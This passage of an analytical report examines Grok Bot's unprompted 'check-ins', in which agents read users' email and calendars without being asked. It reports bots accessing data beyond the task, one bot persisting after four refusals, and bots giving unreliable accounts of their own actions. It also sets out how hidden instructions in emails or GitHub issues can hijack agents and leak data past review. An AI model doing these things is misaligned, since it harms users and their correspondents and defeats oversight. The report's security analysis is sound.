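The date of the changelog entry would help establish how much warning people had. If xAI published the entry with version 1.0 in November, it probably came too late for NewCore's employees, as the announcement did.

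The terms "wake" and "check-in" would also have been easy to misread. In September, Cursor wrote that a bot "wakes" when another bot sends it a message, so a user who later read about background wakes might have thought of bots handing work to each other. In an office, a check-in is usually a short conversation about how things are going, so few people would expect one to involve a search of their inbox.

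The onboarding message would be better evidence than the documentation that xAI warned users about part of this behavior. The message explains together that bots work while the user is away and that they use her apps. Cursor's help page also includes both facts, but separately, one under the cloud computer and the other under plugins.

### How xAI documented other background activity

xAI left this out even though it gives users detailed information about routines. It tells them that scheduled runs of a routine must be at least five minutes apart, that all of a user's routines together can run up to 300 times an hour, and that the app keeps the 20 most recent run records for each routine. Each run also counts against the user's weekly allowance. xAI advises users whose allowance is running out too quickly to pause routines they don't need, but it doesn't say whether check-ins also use the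 allowance.

Cursor was equally specific about a feature that lets a user teach a bot by demonstration. The feature records the screen for up to ten minutes and doesn't record microphone audio. A user could therefore know in advance what it would and wouldn't record, and for how long.

Cursor also warned that a test run of a routine does real work and can "navigate websites, change files, and call connected tools". Users needed to be told almost the same thing about check-ins, that they can call connected tools. Cursor gave this warning even for a test that users start themselves by pressing a button.

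xAI may simply have been slow to update its pages. It was changing the product several times a day, and check-ins may have begun as an experiment that the people writing the documentation knew little about. This could well explain September. It is a weaker excuse for the revision of 19 November, since the support team had been able to explain the feature two weeks earlier.

One sentence in the September documentation was misleading, not just incomplete. Cursor told users that a bot's transcript "shows tool activity" alongside normal messages, and a request to read a calendar is tool activity. But according to Ubergizmo, check-ins leave no record in the chat. An employee who relied on the help page and found nothing in the transcript would have concluded that her bot had done nothing.

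### What a new user could have known on 4 November

Suppose a careful employee started using Grok Bot on 4 November, read the onboarding message before it scrolled away, and then spent the evening reading the launch posts and help pages. The table is based on the assumptions that the message was the one Ubergizmo describes and that Cursor's page hadn't changed since September.

| Her question | Could she have known? | Why |
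|---|---|---|
| Do bots work while my laptop is shut? | Yes | Cursor states it directly, and the onboarding message implies it. |
| Do they use the apps I connect? | Yes | The onboarding message and the help pages agree on this. |
| Might a bot offer to do work I haven't mentioned? | Probably | xAI's announcement of version 1.0, dated 2 November, describes such offers. |
| Can xAI's servers start a turn when I have asked for nothing? | Only by inference | The help page mentions background work. The changelog may have been clearer, if the entry existed by then. |
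| Will the bot read my email and calendar during such a turn? | No | Ubergizmo found no statement of this in the onboarding message or the documentation. |
| How often will it look, and in which apps? | No | The help page gives limits for routines only. |
| Will the chat show me that it looked? | No, and she would probably have guessed wrong | Cursor wrote that the transcript shows tool activity. |
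| If I decline a bot's offer of recurring checks, do the check-ins stop? | No | The help page explains how to pause or delete a routine, which is a different thing. |

When she went to bed, the employee would have known that her bot could take initiative and had access to her email, but not that it might read her email in order to take initiative. She might have guessed, but a guess would have given her little to act on, since she couldn't tell whether the bot checked every hour or once a month, or whether it read her email at all.

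NewCore specializes in controlling agents, yet it got its explanation of the check-ins from xAI's support team. This is only modest evidence that the documentation was inadequate, because security researchers often write to vendors even when they have a good idea of the cause.

Hoorvitch's complaint about the documentation is stronger than the low readership of help pages would suggest. Most employees probably click through setup screens and never open a help page, so a skeptic could object that better notice would have changed very little. But an administrator deciding whether 500 colleagues may connect their email needs to read the relevant page only once, and a journalist or a rival security firm can read it and ask questions in public.

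xAI could have disclosed the check-ins in one sentence, such as "From time to time, your bot reads your connected apps without being asked, to look for work it could offer to do." Publishing that sentence might not have given xAI permission to do the reading, but it would have let an administrator raise the matter before anyone connected an inbox.

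## Whether connecting an app permits the bot to read it unprompted

The two NewCore employees had connected their apps themselves, so xAI can say that they gave the bots access. *Des bots Grok installés sur les ordinateurs des employés* calls the access "unauthorized", which is technically wrong because the employees had approved the connections. xAI and NewCore disagree about what that approval covered.

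On one view, connecting an app gives a bot standing access, so it may read the app whenever that could help the user, until she disconnects it. On the other, she grants access only for the work she gives the bot, and it should not read her data between jobs. xAI hasn't explicitly argued for standing access, but its support team assumed it, since a bot on a check-in uses the connections before it has any work to do. Hoorvitch's complaint that nobody asked users makes sense only if they hadn't already agreed by connecting the app.

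### What a sign-in records

When a user approves a connection through OAuth, the service records her account, the program she approved and a list of scopes. A scope is a named permission for one kind of data or operation. Google, for example, has one calendar scope that shows only the times a person is busy, another for reading events, and a third for viewing, editing and deleting events on every calendar she can open, including those that colleagues share with her. The program's developer chooses which scopes to request, and the user can mostly just accept or refuse them.

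The approval usually lasts far longer than the visit to the sign-in page. An access token often expires after about an hour, but many services also issue a refresh token, which a program can exchange for new access tokens without involving the user. Google calls this offline access and intends it for times when the user isn't present. A refresh token can keep working for months or years, until the user or an administrator revokes it. Grok Bot needs something like a refresh token to run a routine at eight every morning. Technically, then, the user has agreed to access while she is away, which is the best support the sign-in offers for xAI's defense.

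The record doesn't specify the purpose of the access or who may prompt it. A company can describe its purposes in a privacy policy, and the service can hold the company to them by contract, but the token works the same way whatever the policy contains. The sign-in page gave the user no place to limit the purpose, and she could have clicked the same button whether she meant to allow reading at any time or only when she asked. This weakens the argument, which a defender of standing access might make, that a user who set no limit accepted any purpose.

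Engineers could record more detail about what a user has permitted. One extension to OAuth lets a program request permission for a single action, such as paying a specific amount to a specific account, though ordinary email and calendar services rarely support it. A more familiar example is the iPhone, whose owner can let an app use her location once, only while she is using the app, or at any time. xAI could have given users a similar choice between letting the bot read a connected app only on request and letting it also read the app to look for work.

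Since October, Grok Bot has been able to use Calendar, Reminders, Contacts and Home on iOS and Android. *Grok Bot Can Now Use Your iPhone's Apps, but Not iMessage Yet* (Blake, 2026) describes one Allow button for each app. NewCore recorded no requests to phone apps, so it is unclear whether background check-ins use them.

A saved browser login records even less about what the user permitted than an OAuth approval does. *A deep dive into Grok Bot* explains that bots keep browser sessions on their cloud computer. Websites generally treat whoever holds a session as the user, with no list of scopes to limit what the bot can see.

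### A calendar connected for one meeting

Suppose an employee connects her calendar on a Monday so that a bot can find half an hour for a call with a supplier. The bot reads her week, proposes Wednesday, and sends the invitation once she agrees. At two in the morning the following Monday, xAI's servers start a check-in, and the bot requests her calendar again. The first access token has expired, so Cursor's servers use the refresh token to get another, and Google returns the events. The call took place five days earlier, and she hasn't given the bot anything to do since.

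A defender of standing access would say that the user set up a general helper and left it connected. SpaceXAI told customers in its launch post that bots "get sharper the more you work together", which describes a continuing relationship. A manager who gives a human assistant access to her calendar expects him to check it without being asked, and she would be annoyed if he let a double booking pass because nobody had told him to look.

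But the manager and her assistant have agreed on what his job is, and she knows that he looks. The employee in the example asked for one meeting. The same launch post invites customers to "hand off the work", but someone who hands off one task hasn't obviously asked the bot to look for more. Leaving the calendar connected is also little evidence that the employee agreed to this. Disconnecting an app is a chore, she would have to sign in again for the next meeting, and many people have old connections they forgot about years ago.

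The task-based view has its own weakness, because tasks don't always have clear limits. If the supplier asks to move the call, most people would want the bot to check the calendar again without a fresh instruction. And if the employee had told the bot to "help with my client accounts", almost any look at her calendar might count as part of the task. xAI could defend many check-ins this way without claiming standing access.

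The job a user gives a bot is a useful guide to what it may read unprompted. A bot that manages her schedule can plausibly check for double bookings at night, but a bot that files expenses has little reason to open her code repositories. NewCore's second bot does badly by this standard, because it sent requests to every app its owner had connected, and few jobs need all of them. The owner had also declined recurring work four times. A specific refusal normally limits a general permission, so even someone who thinks connecting an app grants standing access should find this case hard to defend. xAI could answer that she had refused the work and not the reading, but she had no reason to think she needed to refuse them separately.

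OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes free software security advice, lists "excessive agency" among the main risks in applications that use language models, and it distinguishes an agent with too many permissions from one with too much autonomy. The check-ins are mostly a matter of autonomy, since a bot needs the same calendar access to schedule a meeting during the day. In its December 2025 list of risks in agentic applications, OWASP recommends short-lived, narrow permissions for each task. A developer who followed that advice would have let the bot's access to the employee's calendar lapse once it had arranged the call.

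OWASP wrote this advice to help developers limit the damage when something goes wrong. A company can ignore it and still have its users' permission, so the advice is a better argument against xAI's design than against its claim that users agreed.

### The employer's permission

An employee often can't give full permission alone, because much of what she can read at work isn't hers. Her calendar names clients, her Slack contains colleagues' messages, and the code she sees on GitHub usually belongs to her employer. eWeek reports that SpaceXAI's own staff use bots for recruiting. Recruiters' inboxes contain emails from applicants, who may never have heard of Grok Bot.

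Google and Slack let a company's administrators restrict which outside apps employees may connect. If an administrator approved Grok Bot, the company agreed to let an agent work in its systems on employees' behalf. It is doubtful that the company also agreed to check-ins, because the help pages did not mention them. If the administrator set no restriction, an employee who clicked "approve" may have decided for the whole company without anyone noticing.

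An employer can also agree to the check-ins when an employee would not. Companies often let outside contractors process their email, usually without needing each employee's agreement. If an employer knows about the check-ins and wants them, xAI has a good answer to a complaint about company secrets, but a weaker one to an employee whose work mailbox includes a note from her doctor or union representative. Even her signed consent might not settle the matter. European regulators are skeptical of consent that employees give to employers, because people who depend on a salary can't easily refuse.

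Contracts with clients may set further limits. A confidentiality agreement often allows a consultant to use a client's documents only for a named project. If her bot reads those documents at night to look for other work it could offer, she might be in breach even if nobody outside the firm sees them. Many agreements let a firm use outside service providers, so whether she is in breach would depend on the wording. She would need to know that the bot was reading the documents before she could check whether the agreement allowed it.

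Clients, applicants and friends who write to the employee haven't agreed to let the bot read their messages. Ireland's Data Protection Commission raised this problem on 4 December in its *DPC statement on AI agents, other personalised intelligence tools* (2026). It warned that people who write to someone with a connected agent probably don't know that the agent exists or that it might process their data. The problem also arises when a user asks a bot to summarize her inbox. Check-ins make it worse mainly by adding times when the bot reads these people's messages without even the user deciding that it should.

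### How the GDPR's tests might apply

No regulator has ruled on whether check-ins comply with the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, so how its tests apply to them is a matter of analysis. NewCore's case would be awkward to rule on because the gateway blocked every request and the two employees may not have been in the EU. A case involving a European customer without a gateway would raise the issue more directly.

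Article 5 of the GDPR requires a company to collect personal data for "specified, explicit and legitimate purposes" and not to use the data later in a way that is incompatible with them. xAI could say that the purpose has always been to help the user with her work, and that finding work is part of helping. But that purpose would cover nearly anything, and in a 2013 opinion, European data protection authorities gave "improving users' experience" as an example of a purpose that is usually too vague. If the purpose was instead to schedule meetings, xAI would have to show that looking for other work is compatible with it. Compatibility depends on factors such as how closely the purposes are related, what people would reasonably expect, how sensitive the data are and what safeguards exist. xAI could cite the approval that a bot needs before many changes as a safeguard, but a user who connected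 her calendar for one meeting would have little reason to expect the bot to look for other work.

Under Article 13, a company that collects data from a person must tell her the purposes at the time, but it needs her agreement only if consent is its legal basis. xAI's onboarding message left out that bots look through connected apps for work to do, so the message alone probably doesn't meet this requirement. A privacy policy might supply the missing information. Article 14 sets similar duties toward people whose data a company gets from someone else, such as the supplier in the employee's calendar, with an exception where informing them would take disproportionate effort.

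Article 25 requires that, by default, a company process only the data necessary for each specific purpose. xAI has check-ins on by default, which looks bad, but whether they comply again depends on the purpose. Checking the calendar every night isn't necessary to arrange a call that has already taken place. If the purpose is to find work the user hasn't asked for, some reading is unavoidable, but xAI would have to explain why the bot needs to try every connected app. Compliance therefore depends largely on whether xAI properly established that broader purpose beforehand.

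It is also uncertain which company would be legally responsible for the check-ins. A business that buys software is usually the "controller", which decides why and how to process personal data, and the vendor is a "processor" that follows its instructions. Under Article 28, a processor that starts deciding the purposes itself becomes a controller for that processing. Critics could argue that xAI did this when its servers began sending bots to look for work that no customer had requested. xAI could reply that the customer chose a product with this feature and gave its instructions by signing the contract. That reply would be much stronger if the contract or documentation clearly mentioned the check-ins.

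These questions are familiar to regulators. The Data Protection Commission's September report on five years of supervising AI, *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026), has headings for transparency, legal basis, the right to object and data minimization. Woollacott (2026) noted in *Ireland's DPC reports a 'significant' increase in AI-related engagements* that the regulator expected more cases involving agents.

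### The Irish request about AI training

The Irish regulator has acted on Grok Bot, but reportedly over AI training rather than the check-ins. EconoTimes' *X Confirms Pause in Grok Bot Data Use After Irish Regulator Request* (2026) relays a Politico report that the regulator had asked X, the social network in the same corporate group as xAI, to stop training AI models on information gathered by Grok Bot. The regulator was concerned about material on third parties, and X confirmed that it had suspended the use. The article doesn't mention the check-ins, though readers could easily connect the two because it appeared on 17 November, the day NewCore released its findings.

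The commission's statement of 4 December doesn't name X, xAI or any other company. It describes talks with several global technology companies, some of which had planned to train models on data that agents extracted from private messages. The commission says it secured clear commitments that this will not happen, and that training on private communications does not comply with the GDPR. The statement covers only training, and the commission says it will continue to assess other data protection issues with agents. Background reading could be among those issues, but the commission has taken no position on it.

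The request still has some bearing on the check-ins because, according to Politico, X had already used third-party material from Grok Bot in training. Before the pause, something a bot read about a user's correspondents could therefore have become training data for a future model. Neither EconoTimes nor the commission says whether any of this material came from check-ins.

### Whether reading alone does harm

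xAI can fairly point out that a bot on a check-in of the kind NewCore recorded sends no message and alters no file. If the user ignores the offer, her calendar is exactly as it was, and she has nothing to undo. Software already reads most people's email without asking, too. A spam filter examines every incoming message, day and night, and hardly anyone feels wronged by it. No human being need see what a bot reads, either.

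The comparison with a spam filter is xAI's strongest argument here, but a filter only sorts messages into folders. A bot can put what it reads into an offer, a summary, a file or a post, and its user can't predict which details it will pick out. The filter also normally belongs to the company that already stores the mail. When Grok Bot reads an email, the text enters the model's context, the material the model works from during a turn. Cursor's servers and the company that runs the model therefore each receive a copy, and leaving the original email unchanged doesn't undo that.

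Some of what the bot reads may also remain after the turn ends, in its memory or in files on the shared cloud computer. Suppose the bot finds an appointment at a cancer clinic during its nightly check of the employee's calendar. It might save only that she is busy on Thursday afternoon, or it might also save the reason. If she has also invited it to a team channel in Slack, it could later suggest moving a meeting because of her treatment. This example is invented, but the Data Protection Commission warns of "significant risks" when people connect agents to apps that may contain health data.

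Ancell (2026) reported in *Grok Bot leaks CEO's bank data across company Slack* that Shane Mac, the head of a technology company, had connected Grok Bot to his bank account, and that in October his balances and spending appeared in the company's Slack. She traced the leak to agents sharing one cloud computer.

Mac's case differs from NewCore's in several ways. He lost control of data that a bot had obtained, whereas NewCore's gateway kept the bots from obtaining any. The harm came when the figures were posted in Slack, which is a write action. The reported cause was the shared computer, which is a separate issue from whether xAI's servers may start a turn uninvited. Mac also had better notice. Ancell's article includes the remark that he "should've read the fine print", and SpaceXAI had announced at the launch that a user's bots share a computer.

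The case is still a good argument against the claim that reading is harmless. A balance inquiry changes nothing at the bank, but a bot had to read the figures before they could reach Mac's colleagues. Each additional app a bot reads during a check-in gives it more material that could surface in the wrong place, and the user doesn't know to watch for it.

Reading can also expose a bot to hostile instructions. A language model receives the user's requests and the contents of an email as text in the same context, and it doesn't reliably distinguish instructions from material it should only read. Anyone who knows an employee's address can email her, and anyone can post a report on many GitHub projects, so an outsider can write instructions in the hope that an agent will follow them.

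Krebs on Security (2026) described such an attack in March. The attacker hid an instruction in the title of a report on GitHub, which an automated workflow belonging to the AI coding assistant Cline then processed. By also exploiting other flaws, the attacker got a malicious package into an official update. A security blog that Krebs on Security quotes compared this to a "confused deputy", a program that an outsider tricks into misusing authority someone else gave it. Grok Bot's authority would be the access the employee gave it when she connected her apps.

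The more messages a bot reads, the more likely it is to encounter a hostile instruction. If a fraction *q* of messages contain one, a bot that reads *n* messages has a probability of roughly 1 − (1 − *q*)^*n* of encountering at least one. Suppose, using invented figures, that one message in 10,000 is hostile and that check-ins lead a bot to read 50 messages a day. Over a year it would read 18,250 messages and have about an 84% chance of encountering an attack, though it may well ignore the instruction. If its user instead asked it to read only 50 messages in the whole year, the chance would be about 0.5%.

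Auto Review should stop some of the attacks that get through, such as an attempt to send a message or delete a file. It will probably work less well against attacks that use only reading. An instruction might tell the bot to open a web address containing a few words from a private email, which would reveal those words to whoever runs the website. Because the bot would have sent no message and altered no file, a reviewer looking for risky changes could easily mistake the request for ordinary browsing.

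## Who can stop the check-ins and who can see them

Users had no way to stop the check-ins when NewCore wrote to xAI's support team on 4 November, and Ubergizmo reports that they still had none in the following days. On 12 November, xAI added a proactive messages setting but gave control of it to team administrators, so the person whose inbox the bot reads usually can't turn the check-ins off.

### The proactive messages setting

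The switch for the check-ins is on the Grok Bot page of the Cursor dashboard, under "Bot Capabilities". xAI's guide for administrators, *Teams and enterprises*, says that ordinary members never see that page. Employees without administrator access therefore can't turn the check-ins off, and they may not know whether the check-ins are on unless an administrator tells them.

The setting's name, "Proactive messages," doesn't help administrators much either, because it sounds like it only controls how often the bots send messages. An administrator who has never heard of check-ins could leave it on because her colleagues like getting suggestions, without realizing that it also controls whether bots look through their email at night.

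The name also leaves it unclear whether the switch stops the check-ins or only mutes the offers. If it only muted the offers, the bots would keep reading and users would lose the one visible sign of it. Ubergizmo describes the switch as stopping the check-ins, which makes more sense, since a check-in that can't end in an offer would waste xAI's computing power. Nobody seems to have published a test, though a company with a gateway could run one in a few days.

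xAI has no single rule about defaults. Bots can hand coding jobs to other cloud computers unless an administrator forbids it. But a bot can't have its own email address until an administrator allows it, and a shared bot can't act through one manager's login for everybody until an administrator allows that. A new mailbox starts out empty, whereas check-ins reach into mailboxes with years of correspondence in them, so it is odd that only the mailbox needs permission. xAI could answer that a bot with an address can write to strangers, and that a check-in sends nothing to anyone.

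The default matters most where nobody reviews it, as on Cursor's Teams plan. Every member there has Grok Bot without any action by an administrator, and the administrator has no switch to turn it off. A small firm could have had check-ins running before anyone in charge had heard of Grok Bot. Larger customers on the Enterprise plan have more control, because an administrator must first enable the product and accept its terms. The setup screen covers privacy mode, billing and the available models, and xAI could have asked about check-ins there too.

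The setting was still on by default, and administrators still controlled it, when Ubergizmo described it on 23 November. xAI doesn't appear to have announced any further change by early December.

### What a user can do without an administrator

Many users have no administrator. xAI includes Grok Bot in every paid Cursor plan for individuals, and people can also get it by linking a SuperGrok subscription. Their settings in xAI's app include no control over check-ins, though a few people may have one, since xAI says that options vary by account and that some roll out gradually. To get this privacy setting, a freelancer could presumably switch to a team plan and become her own administrator.

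Her other choice is to limit what a check-in can reach. xAI doesn't say whether disconnecting an app stops the requests to it. It probably does, because Cursor's servers need the stored token to make a call. To be certain, she can also revoke the token at the service, for example in her Google account settings. Neither step stops the check-ins, because xAI's servers could still start a turn and the bot could still look in any apps that remained connected. If the bot has also signed in to her webmail through the browser on its cloud computer, she needs to sign out there too.

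Disconnecting an app also prevents the bot from using it when she asks. Grok Bot lets users disable individual operations within an app, so she could leave the bot able to create calendar events but not list them. This would help somebody who only wants the bot to add appointments, but the bot can't find a free half hour without reading the calendar.

Auto Review may offer a less drastic option. A user could write a rule telling Grok Bot to ask before reading email or calendars unless she has just requested it in chat. If the rule works, a check-in at two in the morning would produce an approval card that would expire while she slept. If she found the card in the morning, she would learn that a check-in had taken place.

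This workaround is untested, and it depends on whether the reviewing model's input includes what started the turn. If it doesn't, the model can't apply the exception for things she has just requested. She would then have to approve every look at her calendar, and would probably give up within a week.

Turning off a bot's notifications is no solution. It would silence the offers on her phone and leave the reading as it was.

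### Why telling the bot to stop does not work

According to Ubergizmo, chat prompts can't stop the check-ins. Users direct everything else the bot does by chat.

The support team called the check-ins automatic, which suggests that an ordinary program on xAI's servers decides when each bot is due for one. The language model receives its context and begins to work only after that program starts a turn. If a user types "stop checking my email", the model can read the request, but the program presumably doesn't read conversations, so it would keep starting check-ins.

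xAI's *Message and collaborate*, a help page of 12 November, describes a "Stop now" message for work that should end immediately. It applies to a turn already under way. An employee who sends it at nine in the evening, when the bot is doing nothing, has nothing to interrupt, and a check-in at two is a new turn.

An instruction in chat could still have some effect. xAI tells users that they can ask a bot to remember a lasting rule, and a check-in that loads the bot's memory would also load the rule. The model might then end the turn without opening any apps. But it would have to follow the rule every time, whereas a switch that prevents the turn from starting doesn't depend on the model. If, as a hypothetical, the model followed the rule in 95% of nightly check-ins, the chance of it reading nothing for 30 nights would be 0.95^30, or about 21%.

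xAI could have made the chat instruction work. A user on a desktop computer can ask a bot to turn its own notifications on or off, and the bot does it. The model has no more natural power over notifications than over check-ins, so xAI must have given it some means of changing that setting. It could give bots a similar means of turning off check-ins. An employee who said "stop looking through my apps" would then get what she asked for, without having to find out which part of the system starts the turns.

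xAI's help page could mislead a user whose bot keeps making uninvited offers. If a bot "keeps starting new work", xAI advises the user to open its chat and ask it to stop. The advice appears in a passage about bots that message one another, where it may well work, but this user would naturally follow it too and think she had dealt with the problem.

### Declining an offer and switching off check-ins

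NewCore's second bot had offered four times to take on recurring work, and its owner had said no each time. She had turned down four "routines", as the software calls them, but this did not affect the check-ins, which ran on xAI's own schedule.

xAI could therefore maintain that the bot respected her refusals, since it apparently created no routine. But in the reply that Le Fil IA quotes, the bot called the declined work recurring checks, so she seems to have turned down a kind of regular looking. It would be too much to say that she had forbidden all background activity. The fairest reading is that she didn't want the bot checking her things regularly on its own, and a check-in does that whoever owns the schedule.

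A human assistant whose manager told him four times not to go through her inbox every morning would understand that he should stop, even if the morning checks had been his idea. xAI's comparison of Grok Bot to a colleague helps its defense elsewhere, but here it makes the second bot's behavior look worse.

Instead of guessing, the bot could have asked after the second or third refusal whether she also wanted it to stop looking for work in the background. But if she had said yes, neither she nor the bot could have turned this off, because Grok Bot had no switch for it at the time.

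### Which records show a check-in

Someone who can't stop the check-ins might at least want to know when they happen. The table sets out the records that could help.

| Record | Who can consult it | What it would show |
|---|---|---|
| Chat history | The user | Nothing, according to Ubergizmo, unless the bot makes an offer |
| Usage chart in the app | The user | Perhaps some overnight usage, if xAI counts check-ins |
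| Audit log | Enterprise administrators | New bots, app sign-ins and routines, but not what bots read |
| Action Recording | Enterprise administrators who have turned it on | Each call to an app and how it ended, without the contents |
| The connected service's own logs | The service, and often the customer's administrator | That a call used the employee's account, and possibly that it came through Grok Bot |
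| A gateway's log | Whoever runs the gateway | Every request that passes through it |

The two records open to ordinary users, the chat transcript and the usage chart, are the least informative. On 12 November xAI was still telling users that the transcript "shows tool activity". The usage chart breaks down consumption by bot or by source. A user with no routines who finds that her bot used part of her allowance overnight could suspect a background check-in, but she couldn't tell what the bot had read.

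Action Recording is much better, because it covers each request to a connected app, the decision that allowed or refused it, and each run of a routine. If an administrator saw a request to an employee's email at 3:10 a.m., when no routine was running, she could suspect a check-in. She couldn't be sure, because xAI doesn't list check-ins among the recorded events, and the request might have come from a long task started the evening before.

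The recording leaves out the inputs to each request and the content of messages, so an administrator can learn that a bot opened an employee's email but not which messages it read. This limits an investigation but also protects the employee, because a complete record of what the bot had seen would give her employer a second copy of her correspondence.

The larger weakness is that few customers are likely to have Action Recording. xAI offers it only on the Enterprise plan and leaves it off by default, and a company must set up its own system to receive the events. By default, then, a customer gets the check-ins but no record of them. Action Recording would have served NewCore's purpose fairly well, but a firm on the Teams plan can't turn it on.

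Enterprise customers can also use Inference Hooks, an xAI beta feature that sends each request to the language model to a security server the customer chooses. The server can block the request before the model runs, and a check-in can't do anything without the model. If the request's text shows that no user or routine started the turn, a company could use the hook to count or block check-ins. xAI doesn't say whether the text shows this.

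A gateway has the advantage that xAI neither writes its log nor decides what goes into it. But the gateway covers only the connections that a company routes through it. If an employee also connects Gmail directly, or signs the bot's browser in to a website, the bot can read there without going through the gateway. NewCore's count of 31 requests therefore includes only what the bots tried through the gateway.

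### Why the bot's own account is weak evidence

An employee on a small plan has little choice but to ask the bot. xAI generally encourages this, and its tips for effective conversations include asking for evidence, such as links, screenshots or "a short action log". The advice is sensible for a finished task. If a bot says it filed 14 receipts, the user can follow the links and count them.

Asking the bot whether it ran a check-in doesn't work, because the user can't follow the check-in as it happens and the bot has no record of it to look up. A statement is evidence only if the speaker would probably have said something else if the facts were different. Suppose a bot runs check-ins on 100 nights and none on another 100, and its history looks the same after all 200. If the user asks each morning whether it did anything, it will be about equally likely to say it was idle after either kind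 of night, so that answer shouldn't change how suspicious she is.

NewCore found the bot's account of its own actions unreliable, according to the opening summary of *Des bots Grok installés sur les ordinateurs des employés*. The finding rests on a single conversation with one bot, but the explanation for it would apply to any bot whose check-ins are missing from the records it can read. If a bot does report having read the calendar at two o'clock, it has presumably found some trace of it, although language models sometimes invent such details.

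xAI could repair this cheaply. After each check-in, Grok Bot could add a line to the chat, for example "Looked at your calendar and email at 2:10 and found nothing to suggest." The user would see it, and the bot could find it when she asked. Several such lines a day would become tiresome, but the app already keeps a separate list of recent runs for each routine, where people can look if they care to. A similar list for check-ins would bother nobody.

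### How other assistants handle unprompted work

Other assistants also start work by themselves. The closest comparison from a large company is OpenAI's ChatGPT Pulse, which prepares updates overnight for the user to read in the morning. At its launch in September 2025, Pulse drew on the user's chats and saved memories, and it could also use Gmail and Google Calendar. Those two connections were off by default, and each user could turn them on or off in settings. OpenAI thus asked for separate permission to read email overnight, which Hoorvitch says xAI should have done.

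A comparison with OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people usually install on their own computers, is more favorable to xAI. OpenClaw has a "heartbeat" that wakes the agent at regular intervals to see whether anything needs attention. Moltbot Tutorial's *Proactive Messages*, a guide that uses one of the agent's earlier names, describes a sequence much like Grok Bot's check-ins, in which the bot wakes up, checks things, and sends a message if it finds something worth saying. In early 2026 the heartbeat ran every half hour unless the user changed it. So xAI didn't invent unprompted check-ins or the practice of having them on by default.

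Grok Bot and OpenClaw differ in who controls the check-ins. An OpenClaw user can turn the heartbeat off, change its interval or set quiet hours in a configuration file. She may find the file tedious to edit, but she doesn't need anyone's permission, because both the file and the program that wakes the agent are on her own machine.

Snippbot, a much smaller assistant, has a switch that turns off proactive behavior for each agent, and it keeps a history of runs. It also tracks when a user is normally active and suggests times for new jobs, such as a daily digest at 8:55 for someone who starts work at nine. These jobs resemble Grok Bot's routines more than its check-ins, because the user has asked for the digest and the software only suggests the time. Snippbot's optional quiet hours, 22:00 to 08:00 by default, are meant to prevent notifications outside working hours. A similar setting in Grok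 Bot might stop notifications to employees at night while the bot continued reading.

Three products are a small sample, and two of them serve people who set up their own software. They show that a user-level switch is easy to build, and Pulse shows that a large company could launch an overnight assistant with email access off. They provide little evidence about what suits a firm with 500 employees, where the person using the bot is often not the person responsible for the data.

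### The case for administrator control

xAI's decision to give administrators the switch suits such a firm well. The employer is responsible for client files and customer records, and it can't rely on 500 people each finding the right setting. One administrator can turn off the check-ins for everyone in a few seconds. If only employees had switches, a company that had promised to keep a client's documents away from automated tools would have to get every employee to turn the check-ins off.

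A company may also have good reasons to keep the feature on. SpaceXSI presents version 1.0 as a teammate for groups, with bots that follow up on unfinished tasks and anticipate what a team needs next. If ten people rely on a shared bot to notice unanswered customer requests, one of them shouldn't be able to turn off its check-ins for the other nine.

These arguments support letting an administrator turn check-ins off and keeping shared bots under the administrator's control. They are much weaker reasons to stop an employee from turning off check-ins on her personal bot. If she did, the company would lose some offers of help that she didn't want. An employer that insists on having the bot read her mailbox for possible work could make that a policy and tell her.

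Grok Bot already has a setting that accommodates both interests. For commands that bots run on employees' own computers, an administrator sets the limit on what anyone may allow, and employees can choose a stricter setting for themselves. The administrator can forbid such commands throughout the company, but she can't force an employee to let a bot run them without asking. If check-ins had followed the same rule, NewCore's second employee could have turned them off for her own bot the first time it offered to look at something regularly, and an individual subscriber could have done the same.
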